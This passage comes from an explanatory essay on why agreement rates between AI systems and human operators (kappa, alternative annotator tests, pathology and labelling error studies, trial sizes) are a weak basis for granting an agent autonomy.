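| Approves all 1,000, while the operator approves 970 | 97% | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Approves 500 of 1,000, as the operator does | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

### When one answer dominates

The first and last rows have the same agreement rate, yet kappa is 0.14 in one and 0.90 in the other. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti criticized kappa for this in 1990. If nearly all refund requests are legitimate, two careful judges should approve nearly all of them, but the formula for kappa subtracts most of their agreement as expected by chance.

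They described a second paradox. Suppose all 50 disagreements were requests that the AI approved and the operator rejected. The AI would now be consistently laxer than the operator, yet the agreement rate would still be 95% and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.16.

Defenders of kappa reply that the low score describes the first row fairly. Werner Vach argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on how common each answer is follows from its purpose and does no harm. The AI and the operator each rejected 30 requests, but only five were the same, so they barely agree on which requests are bad. This matters if the company reviews requests to catch bad ones. Elangovan and colleagues similarly note that when one label dominates, even consistent labels can come from an unreliable process, particularly if agreement on the rarer labels is low.

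The middle row is a good reason to keep some correction for chance. The AI in that row approves everything, so it can't detect a bad request, yet it beats the first AI on both agreement rate and AC1. AC1 solves the problem that Feinstein and Cicchetti raised, but in doing so it gives this AI the higher score.

Their companion paper proposed a remedy, which was to report agreement on each answer separately, much as the FDA recommends for medical tests. The first AI and the operator agree on 97% of approvals and 17% of rejections. These two figures are more useful than any single coefficient because they show where the disagreement lies. They also remove the need to compare kappas across tasks with different approval rates, a comparison that is rarely meaningful.

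None of these figures shows whether the AI or the operator is right, because they would be the same whichever of the two had missed 25 of 30 bad requests.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

Judging whether an agreement coefficient is high enough requires a standard. A common one is that an AI should agree with people as well as they agree with each other. The model that labelled agent errors for *AlphaDiana* would meet this standard, since on average it agreed with the two human labellers slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

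A sensible standard is to require an AI to agree with human operators at least as often as they agree with each other. Competent people disagree, so demanding 100% agreement would be unreasonable, and human agreement shows what is achievable on a given task. Under the right conditions, an AI meets this standard exactly when it is at least as accurate as the operators. Suppose two operators each get 10% of yes-or-no requests wrong, independently of each other, so they agree on 82% of requests. An AI with error rate $e$, whose errors are also independent, agrees with each operator on a share $0.9 - 0.8e$ of requests, which is at least 82% exactly when $e$ is 10% or less.

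But errors cluster on hard cases, which makes the operators' agreement with each other a poor benchmark for an AI. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 requests are hard and that two operators each get half of those wrong, independently, so that they agree on 90 of the 100. An AI that gets all 80 easy requests right and all 20 hard ones wrong agrees with each operator on the 80 easy requests and on the ten hard ones that operator also gets wrong. Its agreement with each operator is 90%, the same as the operators' agreement with each other. An AI that gets all 100 right would also have 90% agreement, so the benchmark can't distinguish an AI that is 80% accurate from a perfect one.

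An AI that copies an operator can also score higher on agreement than one that makes no mistakes. In the earlier case, where the two operators agree on 82% of requests, an AI that copied one of them would agree with that operator 100% of the time and with the other 82% of the time. Its average would be 91%, compared with 90% for an AI that never erred. A company can reduce this problem by comparing the AI only with operators whose decisions it did not learn from, though operators who had the same training may still make the same mistakes.

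Elangovan and colleagues found the effect of contested cases in real data. In one of their datasets, five people had labelled each pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers had a 2024 model, Claude 3 Sonnet, label each pair 20 times and took its most common answer. Overall, the human annotators had an alpha of 0.70 with one another and the model had an alpha of 0.72 with the human majority, so by the usual standard the model was as good as a person.

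They then separated the items by how far the people had agreed.

| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between model and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| At most three agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model looked better than people only where people disagreed. One reason is that the human score comes from individuals, while the model is compared with their majority label, which is steadier than any one person's. Another is that human agreement on contested items is very easy to match. If two people give different labels, a third label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other, even if it is random. In a simulation with two human labels per item, random labels could look as good as human ones when enough items were contested.

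The perfect score in the top row is somewhat unfair to the model, since the researchers selected those items for being unanimous. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with the other five on some of them. Even so, the model disagreed with the unanimous human answer on 11% of these items, and on 20% in a similar dataset. Newer models may well do better, but the same calculation can make any model look better than it is. An organisation can avoid much of the problem by reporting the AI's agreement separately for clear and contested cases. To do this it needs several human decisions on each case, because contested cases can't be identified from one operator's log.

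### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal test of whether a language model can replace human annotators in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items.

The researchers set aside one annotator at a time. On each item, they compare how well the model's label matches the remaining annotators' labels with how well the excluded person's label does. The model gets credit if it does at least as well as the person, and the person gets credit for doing at least as well as the model, so both get credit for a tie. Write $\rho^f$ for the share of items on which the model gets credit and $\rho^h$ for the person's share. The model beats that annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that

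$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper. After a correction for running several tests at once, the model passes if it beats at least half the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues tried this with six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompting methods. But success depended on the task. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a border was irregular. An overall agreement rate would not show that difference.

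The test is far better than comparing two percentages by eye, because it accounts for sampling error and doesn't hold the model to a higher standard than a person. Two features make it less suitable for granting autonomy, though. The first is the allowance $\varepsilon$, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A larger allowance for replacing expensive people may be reasonable when the labels are used for research. For an agent that acts alone it seems backwards, because jobs that require experts are often those where mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues do suggest a stricter pass mark in high-stakes domains, which would partly compensate.

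The test also rewards agreement with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of answers, a judge that always gives the annotators' majority answer achieves a perfect score. This is reasonable when the majority is the best available guide to the truth. But suppose three clerks had all missed the memo about airport taxis. An AI that followed the current policy would lose to all three on every taxi claim, while an AI that repeated their mistake would tie.

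A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), no longer requires the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares the mixed panel's alpha with the all-human panel's. The model passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10% and there is enough data to rule out luck. For example, if the human alpha is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.67.

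With step-by-step reasoning prompts, current models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompting method for each combination raised the number to 95. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on four other datasets. So an organisation can't infer from a model's success on one task that it will match people on another.

Omar and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence in favour of using agreement. One of their datasets contains small photographs with known correct labels, and individual people labelled them correctly 94% of the time. The test used only human labels, yet eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the people passed it, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

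That is an impressive result on a task where people are accurate and each photograph has one right answer. The researchers also simulated a bias shared by the humans and the model, and models noisier than the humans still passed less than 5% of the time. So the test can still be a good guide to whether a model is worse than the people it would replace. But as Omar and colleagues acknowledge, it can't detect errors the model shares with those people, and a model that passes may reproduce all of them.

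The test also becomes uninformative when people hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was higher. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately compare a model with weak annotators to make it look good. Anyone who gives an AI more autonomy because it agrees with its operators should also report how well the operators agree with each other.

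### Questions with more than one defensible answer

These tests treat disagreement mainly as noise around a correct answer. Some questions have no single correct answer, and forcing people to choose one can make the better AI look worse.

Suppose 20 of 100 refund requests fall under a clause so vague that either decision is defensible, while the other 80 each have one right answer. The operator approves the 20 and gets the 80 right. One AI also gets the 80 right but rejects the 20, so it agrees with the operator on 80% of requests without making an indefensible decision. Another approves the 20 but gets ten of the 80 wrong, so it makes ten indefensible decisions yet agrees with the operator on 90% of requests. A company that chose between them by agreement would pick the second AI.

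*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem under the name rating indeterminacy. It distinguishes forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, from a response set, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. With a response set, someone who could accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" ticks both.

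A person who finds both labels reasonable might habitually choose "not toxic" while a model chooses "toxic", so they would seem to disagree even though they read the comment the same way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices cannot recover their response sets, meaning the labels they find reasonable, unless the options already cover every case. One way to ensure this is to add a "maybe" option that raters must choose when both answers fit.

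The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports experiments with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Models chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than models chosen using response sets. The size of the gap depends on how many cases allow more than one reasonable rating.

The number of raters matters too. In simulations for the earlier version, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the wider population of raters on 30% of items. The simulated opinions varied widely, so the figure would be much lower for routine refunds. But a single operator provides only one rating per case, which doesn't show whether colleagues would have decided differently.

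Pooling many raters can also hide disagreement. Omar and colleagues tested models on chatbot conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled everyone's labels. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed within every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Agreement with the average annotator therefore did not imply agreement with every group the labels were supposed to represent.

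Anyone measuring an agent's agreement with its operator should first separate cases where policy allows either decision from settled ones. When either decision is allowed, neither a match nor a mismatch with the operator should affect whether the agent is granted autonomy.

### When models agree with each other

Two studies from 2026 show that an AI's agreement with another AI can differ greatly from its agreement with people. This matters when people are slow and inconsistent, because checking the AI against another AI may then seem like a good substitute.

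The first study, from astronomy, is Mao's *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which tested whether research questions generated from older papers had turned out to matter. An AI judge read each question along with abstracts of later papers and decided whether those papers had answered it, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it. To validate the judge, Mao compared seven raters on 90 questions: five models, a professional annotation team, and a non-expert who was an author of some of the work under evaluation. The two human raters worked separately, without seeing the models' labels or knowing which system had produced each question.

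Their kappa was 0.17. The two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. But each model had a kappa of 0.21 with the professionals and 0.02 with the non-expert. Validating one model against the other would therefore have given a kappa about three times as high as validating either against the professionals.

By the usual standard, whether the five models earned autonomy would depend on whose decisions the organisation compared them with. The kappa between the humans was 0.17. On the same questions, the models' kappas ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional team and from −0.03 to 0.10 with the non-expert, so all five would pass if the team were the operator and fail if the non-expert were.

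The highest kappa between any two of the seven raters, 0.71, was between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, but Mao suggests that they shared a cautious default rather than good judgement. Both almost never chose "answered", which in effect reduced a four-way decision to a two-way one. Mao acknowledges that dismissing the judges who disagreed with the study's main judge, GPT-4.1, is a convenient reading, and adds that kappa tends to be low anyway when one rater uses nearly the same label throughout.

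When Mao reran GPT-4.1 with the same settings, its answers also agreed closely with its first ones, with kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. Kappa fell to 0.57 when neutral codes replaced the label names and the definitions stayed the same, so some of the model's consistency came from the wording of the labels.

The study has no answer key, so it cannot establish that the models were wrong. They might have read the abstracts more carefully than the people did. Mao blames the categories, because the instructions did not define when a question counts as substantially resolved. The non-expert judged that later work had ignored nine questions, and the professionals judged that it had ignored 24. In one test with a known answer, Mao gave GPT-4.1 papers retrieved for a different question, and the share of questions it considered addressed or raised fell from 74% to 20%. The model was clearly responding to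 the evidence, but it still found a connection in a fifth of cases, when it should have found almost none.

The second study did have a human reference. For *NepPlural* (2026), Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina collected Nepali YouTube comments about young people emigrating. Three native speakers labelled 300 of them by the commenter's stance, main motive, values and emotion. They could also mark a comment as expressing no view on migration, and at least two of the three did so for 116 comments (39%). Their average kappa was 0.55.

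Three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the same comments under three procedures. In the first two, the models had to assign a stance, motive, value and emotion to every comment. The table gives the models' kappa with one another and their F1 scores against the native speakers' labels, averaged so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

| Procedure | Kappa among the models | F1 against native speakers |
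|---|---|---|
| Comments in batches, every comment labelled | 0.17 | 0.32–0.39 |
| One comment at a time, every comment labelled | 0.72 | 0.47–0.49 |
| One comment at a time, "no view" allowed | 0.65 | 0.67–0.75 |

Under the second procedure, the models agreed with each other more than the native speakers did, but they assigned a view to all 116 comments that the native speakers thought expressed none. Those labels would have passed a quality check based on the models' agreement. Letting the models answer "no view" made their labels much better, even though they agreed with each other slightly less.

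The instructions caused most of these errors by ruling out the right answer. On comments where the reference labels recorded a view, the same forced labels scored 0.83 to 0.86. An agent that can only approve or reject a request, with no option to ask for more information, can make the same kind of error. If its operator has the same two options, they can agree perfectly on cases that neither should have decided.

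The native speakers' labels are a majority vote among three members of the research effort, so they are a good reference but could be wrong. To compare models and people fairly, Nyachhyon and colleagues also scored each native speaker against labels on which the other two agreed. The native speakers averaged 0.75, and the models that could answer "no view" scored between 0.75 and 0.86. These models were therefore as good as an individual native speaker on comments that people found reasonably clear.

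All three models still made some of the same mistakes. One commenter asked how much a person could really save abroad. The native speakers judged that the question expressed no view on migration, but all three models labelled it as supporting migration for economic reasons, even though they had the option to label it as expressing no view.

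## How often operators err, and on which cases

An agreement rate puts useful limits on an AI's accuracy only if somebody knows how often the operator is wrong, and companies that rely on agreement usually haven't measured this. Researchers have measured error rates in other kinds of work, either by comparing people's decisions with a reference standard or by having several people, or one person twice, judge the same cases. The rates ranged from a few percent to more than half, and much of that variation comes from which cases the researchers examined.

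### Errors in routine labels

Annotators who label test data for AI models are a reasonable stand-in for operators doing routine work, since many of the items are easy. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test datasets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and people then checked them. The true figure is probably higher, because an algorithm like this misses some errors.

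Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked, so a comparison between models can still be valid when a few labels are wrong. Wrong labels matter more when an AI has to meet a fixed threshold. If an operator gets 3.3% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, even a perfect AI would agree with the operator only 96.7% of the time in a blind comparison, which is below a 98% threshold like IDC's.

Some items have no label that a careful person would defend. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), an expert reviewed 200 labels from each of four image datasets. Some were plainly wrong, such as a box marked "human" in a photograph where the woman already had her own box. But the researchers' corrected labels give a spread of answers instead of one. For one object, the answers were 73% "can't solve", 19% "cup" and 7% "bottle". An ordinary dataset would record that object as a cup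 or a bottle, with no sign that it was harder to label than the rest.

Auditors make mistakes too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) had one annotator judge whether image labels were correct, and tested the annotator on 30 images whose true labels were known. The annotator gave a verdict on 29 and was right on 86% of them, but accepted 29% of the wrong labels and never rejected a correct one.

The researchers used these rates to correct the audit. If $f_c$ is the share of wrong labels that the annotator accepts, $f_w$ the share of correct labels that the annotator rejects, and $p_{\text{obs}}$ the share of labels that the annotator calls wrong, then the true share of wrong labels is

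$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f_w}{1 - f_w - f_c}$$

An operator who approves or rejects an agent's actions does much the same job. If the operator misses 29% of bad actions and never rejects a good one, a 90% approval rate means that about 14 of every 100 actions were bad and the operator approved about four of them. The 29% is very uncertain, since it comes from only four mistakes. A company would have to test its own operators with planted cases, as Weber and Taneja recommend.

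### Breast biopsies by diagnosis

Some of the best evidence on which cases people get wrong comes from pathology. In the B-Path study, 115 practising US pathologists each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240. They saw one slide per biopsy and did not see anyone else's answers. A panel of three specialists set the reference standard by diagnosing every case separately and then resolving their differences in discussion.

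The four possible diagnoses were benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The pathologists matched the panel on 75.3% of readings. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of the evidence, also cites this figure.

The investigators had deliberately filled the set with difficult cases, so atypia and DCIS each made up 30% of it, whereas most real biopsies are benign. When the investigators recalculated for the mix of diagnoses among US women in their fifties, the panel would have confirmed 92.3% of diagnoses, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*. The increase from 75% comes entirely from the case mix.

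The table gives the results by diagnosis. The middle column comes from a follow-up in which 49 pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later.

| Diagnosis | Pathologists who gave this diagnosis when the panel did | Agreement between one pathologist's two readings | Diagnoses that the panel would confirm at the real-world mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 98% |
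| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 70% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 38% |
| Benign | 87% | 84% | 97% |

When the panel diagnosed atypia, 48% of readings agreed (first column). But when a pathologist in ordinary practice diagnoses atypia, the panel would agree only 38% of the time (last column), and would usually call the biopsy benign instead. Benign biopsies are so common that the small share that pathologists misread as atypia outnumbers the real cases they recognise. A 92% average therefore includes a diagnosis that is wrong more often than right, at least by the panel's standard.

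That standard is imperfect because the panel members agreed unanimously on only 75% of cases before discussing them, and nobody has shown that their diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. The ASCO Post quotes the investigators' view that there is "not always a 'right' or 'wrong' diagnosis" for these lesions. In practice, pathologists can also look at more slides, order special stains and ask a colleague, so the 48% probably understates how often they diagnose atypia correctly in real patients. But whether atypia is hard to recognise or hard to define, matching one pathologist's diagnosis of it is weak evidence that an AI is right.

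Other tissue shows a similar pattern. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*, a systematic review, covers biopsies of the lining of the womb. In one of its studies, agreement among three pathologists was 99.4–100% on normal tissue but as low as 74.9% on a precancerous condition. Across six studies, agreement on that condition ranged from 7.1% to 98.1%. This range is too wide for a company to assume that an operator error rate from a published study applies to its own staff.

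### Slips and systematic errors

Some operator errors are slips, as when a tired operator approves a claim they would reject tomorrow. Others are systematic, as when the clerk who missed the memo about airport taxis keeps misjudging those claims. An AI can predict systematic errors but not slips. Slips therefore lower the agreement rate of every AI, however good, while systematic errors lower it only for an AI that doesn't repeat them.

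Asking someone to judge the same case twice reveals slips. On atypia, a pathologist's second reading of a slide matched the first only 53% of the time, and two different pathologists agreed 43% of the time. So most of the disagreement between pathologists would have occurred even if the same person had done both readings.

People reverse themselves less often on easier judgements. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course twice scored 15 tumour samples for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. They changed their verdict on whether a sample passed a 1% cutoff in 4.1% of comparisons, and on whether it passed a 50% cutoff in 8.6%. At the 50% cutoff, 171 results changed from negative to positive and 207 from positive to negative, which is roughly what one would expect from slips.

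Since two opposite verdicts on one sample can't both be right, at least 4.3% of the readings at the 50% cutoff were wrong.

When several professionals judge the same cases separately, as in a noise audit, comparing their judgments reveals personal habits that they don't all share. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ among an international group*, nine breast pathologists separately graded the severity of DCIS on more than 400 slides. Some tended to give lower grades and others higher ones. If a hospital compared an AI only with a pathologist who grades low, the AI would be marked down for grading correctly.

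Some disagreements arise because the item is ambiguous, not because of a slip or an annotator's habits. Chew and colleagues tested their model of labelling error on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged how the two sentences in each pair relate. The researchers estimated that a typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 6% of clear pairs and 35% of ambiguous ones, which is about a ninefold increase in the odds. Part of this gap is circular, because they identified the ambiguous pairs from patterns in the annotations themselves.

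Two months later, the same annotators reviewed their own answers. They were less likely to reject an answer on an ambiguous item than on a clear one, so their original answers on ambiguous items were mostly deliberate. Once the researchers accounted for ambiguity, sentence length and overlap in wording did not help predict errors.

None of these comparisons can reveal an error that everybody makes every time. Somebody has to go back to the source and check.

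### Averaging bias in summary checking

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for an error of this kind among people who check summaries. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it. But most test datasets record a single human verdict per summary, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that people approve a summary when most of it is right.

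The researchers had no human verdicts on individual sentences, so they used five language models as judges (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B). Each judge marked every sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0), across four benchmarks containing about 22,000 summaries. The researchers then calculated the minimum of each summary's marks, which applies the strict definition, and the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.

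If people applied the strict definition and a judge never erred, the minimum would match the human verdict every time, and the mean would track it less closely. So if human verdicts correlate at least as well with the mean, people are probably not applying the strict definition. An unreliable judge could produce the same pattern, since one false alarm pulls the minimum to zero but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their model of how errors arise, judge errors alone can't produce the pattern while the judge's error rate stays below a threshold, which they calculate for each benchmark.

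They also reviewed sentences by hand. Among the summaries labeled "faithful", they selected those with at least one sentence that all five judges had flagged. A reviewer then compared those sentences with the source, in up to 25 summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fitted human labels better | "Faithful" summaries to which all five judges objected | Flagged sentences that the reviewer confirmed as unfaithful |
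|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Of the 78 sentences, the reviewer found 61 unfaithful, 6 faithful and 11 unclear. The errors varied in seriousness. One summary put Barcelona six points clear in the league, when the source said the manager was six games from the title. Others merely picked up stray website text, such as an invitation to click for more football news.

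The reviewer looked only at cases where all five judges had objected, so the confirmation rates of 50% to 89% are not error rates for the human labels. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of "faithful" labels that were wrong, between 1% and 2% on AggreFact-CNN and around 30% on AggreFact-Other. This estimate treats sentences as if they were summaries and leaves out every error that at least one judge missed.

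A small gap between the two correlations also does not rule out lax labelling. Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators who approved some summaries because at least half the sentences were right. On data resembling DiverSumm, the mean and the minimum fitted equally well even when 40% of the labels came from this rule.

The evidence that approved summaries contain errors seems solid to me. The evidence that averaging is the cause is weaker, for several reasons.

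No human judged the "faithful" summaries in HaluEval, which has the highest confirmation rate. Its creators took reference summaries from news articles and assumed that they were faithful. Some of the datasets behind AggreFact collected judgements on individual claims or errors and then applied the strict definition, so annotators there are more likely to have overlooked a mistake than to have let accurate sentences outweigh it. On AggreFact-Other, for two of the five judges, approving a summary if any of its sentences was supported fitted the labels better than using the mean did. Hardly anyone would check summaries that way, so this result suggests that the data are messy. Of the sentences that the researchers sampled from that benchmark to test the judges, 54% were fragments or otherwise unclear.

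The check on the judges is also less conclusive than the paper claims. According to the main text, every judge's error rate is below the threshold, confidence interval included. But in an appendix table, all five judges' intervals on AggreFact-CNN cross the 17.5% threshold; Qwen3-4B's runs from 5% to 23%. The reviewers were the researchers themselves, and they could tell which sentences the judges had flagged because only those needed a verdict.

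Zhang and colleagues' follow-up avoids the problem with HaluEval because it uses two more datasets in which people had labelled every sentence. The researchers split each sentence into separate claims. All five judges found an unsupported claim in 13.9% of the sentences that people had approved in one dataset, and in 9.8% in the other. The researchers inspected ten sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from the first and five from the second. One sentence gave the wrong number for a council resolution. Another reported unanimous support where the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". Mistakes like these are easy to miss when the rest of the sentence is right.

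If human labels tend to excuse a single error, for whatever reason, an automatic checker that also excuses it will agree with people more often than one that applies the definition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement with human labels measures how closely a checker follows human behaviour rather than how well it follows the definition.

An operator who approves an agent's written work could easily have the same habit. Suppose an agent drafts ten-sentence replies to customers, and each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being right. About 40% of the replies will contain an error, but almost all will be mostly right, so an operator who approves on overall impression will approve nearly every one.

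### How an average hides the hard cases

Suppose that 95% of a company's cases are easy, and the AI and the operator agree on 99.5% of those. On the other 5%, they agree 60% of the time. Their overall agreement rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.995 + 0.05 \times 0.60 \approx 0.975$$

An agreement rate of 97.5% would satisfy most of the promotion rules companies have proposed. But in 1,000 cases, the AI and the operator would disagree on about 25, and 20 of those would be among the 50 hard cases.

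The operator's errors are also concentrated in the hard cases, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the operator is wrong on 3% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, roughly as the pathologists were on benign diagnoses and atypia. The AI's error rate can differ from the operator's by at most the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of easy cases, the AI is wrong on between 2.5% and 3.5% of them. If they disagree on 40% of hard cases, the AI could be wrong on anywhere from 10% to 90%. The agreement rate therefore narrows down the AI's accuracy only on the easy cases, which nobody was worried about.

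Across all cases, the same calculation puts the AI's error rate between about 3% and 8%. That range is correct and looks reassuring, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the AI will do with a hard case.

The average also depends on the share of cases that are hard. If that share rises from 5% to 10%, the agreement rate falls to 95.6%, even though neither the AI nor the operator has changed. The same AI could therefore pass a 97% threshold one month and fail it the next.

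To report agreement separately for easy and hard cases, a company has to sort them without using the AI's answers. Operators' own impressions help a little. In the B-Path study, pathologists matched the panel on 81% of the readings they rated as less difficult and on 62% of the rest. Their confidence was about as informative, with 79% agreement when they felt confident and 60% when they didn't. Because confident pathologists still differed from the panel about one time in five, sorting by confidence would leave many hard cases in the easy group.

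### What a short trial can establish

Rare cases also need large trials. Suppose a trial covers 250 cases, of which 5% are hard. That is about 12 hard cases. Suppose too that the AI and the operator agree on all 12. If their true disagreement rate on hard cases is $p$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 12 is $(1 - p)^{12}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

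At the usual 95% confidence level, agreement on all 12 hard cases is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 22% on hard cases in general. If the AI and the operator agree on all 250 cases, the upper limit on their overall disagreement rate is 1.2%. Both figures are correct, but a company that reports only the second will give the wrong impression about hard cases. It would not be surprising for a trial of 250 cases to include only six hard ones, which would raise the limit for hard cases to 39%.

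Baqar and colleagues' rule lets an agent act alone within limits after 90% approval over 50 actions. With the same 5% share of hard cases, a 50-action trial contains two or three of them on average, and about one trial in 13 contains none. If the agent and the operator agree on both hard cases in a trial with two, their true disagreement rate on hard cases could still be as high as 78%. If they agree on all three in a trial with three, it could still be as high as 63%.

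The rule does not require perfect agreement. Suppose an agent handles every easy case correctly and every hard case wrongly, and its operator catches every mistake. The agent still passes, and earns the right to act alone, if the trial contains five hard cases or fewer, which happens 96% of the time. Baqar and colleagues limit what the agent can then do, which reduces the damage, but the trial itself offers almost no protection against this kind of agent.

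The most harmful mistakes may be rarer still. If one action in 100 could cause serious harm when the agent gets it wrong, a 50-action trial has a 61% chance of including no such action. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, make a similar point about AI that assists doctors. If a serious outcome occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital needs about 1,000 cases, each with an answer settled by experts, to expect ten examples. They treat that as the minimum for detecting the problem and say a precise estimate would need more. They also recommend setting a stricter limit for serious harm before the audit begins, so that many minor successes can't outweigh it.

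Showing that an AI performs well on hard cases requires either waiting for enough of them to arise or using a sample that contains more of them. To show that the AI and the operator disagree on fewer than 5% of hard cases, they would need to agree on 59 in a row. If hard cases make up 5% of the caseload, that means waiting for about 1,180 cases. To show that they disagree on fewer than 1%, they would need to agree on 299 hard cases in a row, which means waiting for nearly 6,000 cases.

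It is cheaper to collect hard cases on purpose, as the B-Path investigators did. Atypia accounts for 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice, but they made it 30% of their set so that they could measure performance on each diagnosis and then weight the results by the real mix. A company could do the same with old cases that its staff had argued over or reversed, as long as someone determines the right answers afresh. If the trial still can't show that a limit has held, Amoei and colleagues propose that the hospital either settle more cases or restrict what the AI handles.

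### Sending hard cases to people

Restricting the AI to easy cases is often sensible, but it raises the agreement rate even if the AI does not improve. In the earlier example, the AI and the operator agreed on 97.5% of all cases. If the AI passes every hard case to a person, they agree on 99.5% of the rest.

The company can reasonably use that figure to justify autonomy on easy cases alone. An AI that passes hard cases to a human can be safe to use even if it would have handled those cases badly. But the AI has to select them before anyone knows the operator's answer, by a rule that will still apply after the trial. The company should also publish the share of cases the AI passes to a human, since an AI can reach almost any agreement rate by keeping only the simplest ones.

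It would be misleading to call cases ambiguous and drop them from the results because the AI and the operator disagreed, or to count every referral as an agreement. A company also can't use an agreement rate measured on easy cases to justify autonomy on hard ones, however long the record.

Real referral rules make mistakes. Suppose the AI refers 80% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones. Of 1,000 cases, it keeps about 902 easy ones and 10 hard ones. It agrees with the operator on 99.1% of these, which still looks excellent. But almost half of the eight or nine disagreements come from the 10 hard cases, and no person will review those cases once the AI acts alone.

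An AI is likely to refer the cases it is unsure about, so the hard cases it keeps will tend to be ones it finds easy. For example, neither the clerk nor the AI doubted the currency of the receipts from Toronto, so the AI would have had no reason to refer them. The company could find errors like this by having someone work out the right answer for a random sample of the cases the AI keeps, including those where it agrees with the operator.

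Referral also leaves people with harder cases. If 5% of cases are hard, and operators are wrong on 40% of those and 1% of the easy ones, they are wrong on about 3% of all cases. After the AI takes over the easy cases, the same operators will be wrong on 40% of the cases they still handle.

Studies of breast biopsies show how much a measured error rate can depend on which cases are sampled. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* describes a review of how often pathologists misread benign lesions as DCIS. The rate was at most 3.2% in six studies that sampled lesions consecutively, at random or in fixed proportions. It was as high as 34.5% in five studies made up only of cases selected for a second opinion.

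A manager who compares an AI's error rate on easy cases with the staff's error rate on hard ones might conclude that the AI is far better and should take over the hard cases too. A fair comparison requires giving both the same cases. People who get only hard cases also need more time per case, and often a second opinion. When a doctor and an AI disagree, Amoei and colleagues recommend having another clinician judge the case independently, instead of letting the doctor or the AI decide.

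## What happens when models are trained on fallible people's judgements

A company that wants an AI to check expense claims will probably train it on years of decisions by the clerk who missed the memo about airport taxis. Developers can train a model on human judgements by adjusting it until its answers match people's, or by letting it produce work and reinforcing whatever people approve. Either way, the model learns from people who are sometimes wrong, and the company may later use the same people's judgements to decide whether the model can work alone.

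### Reporting the truth or predicting the person

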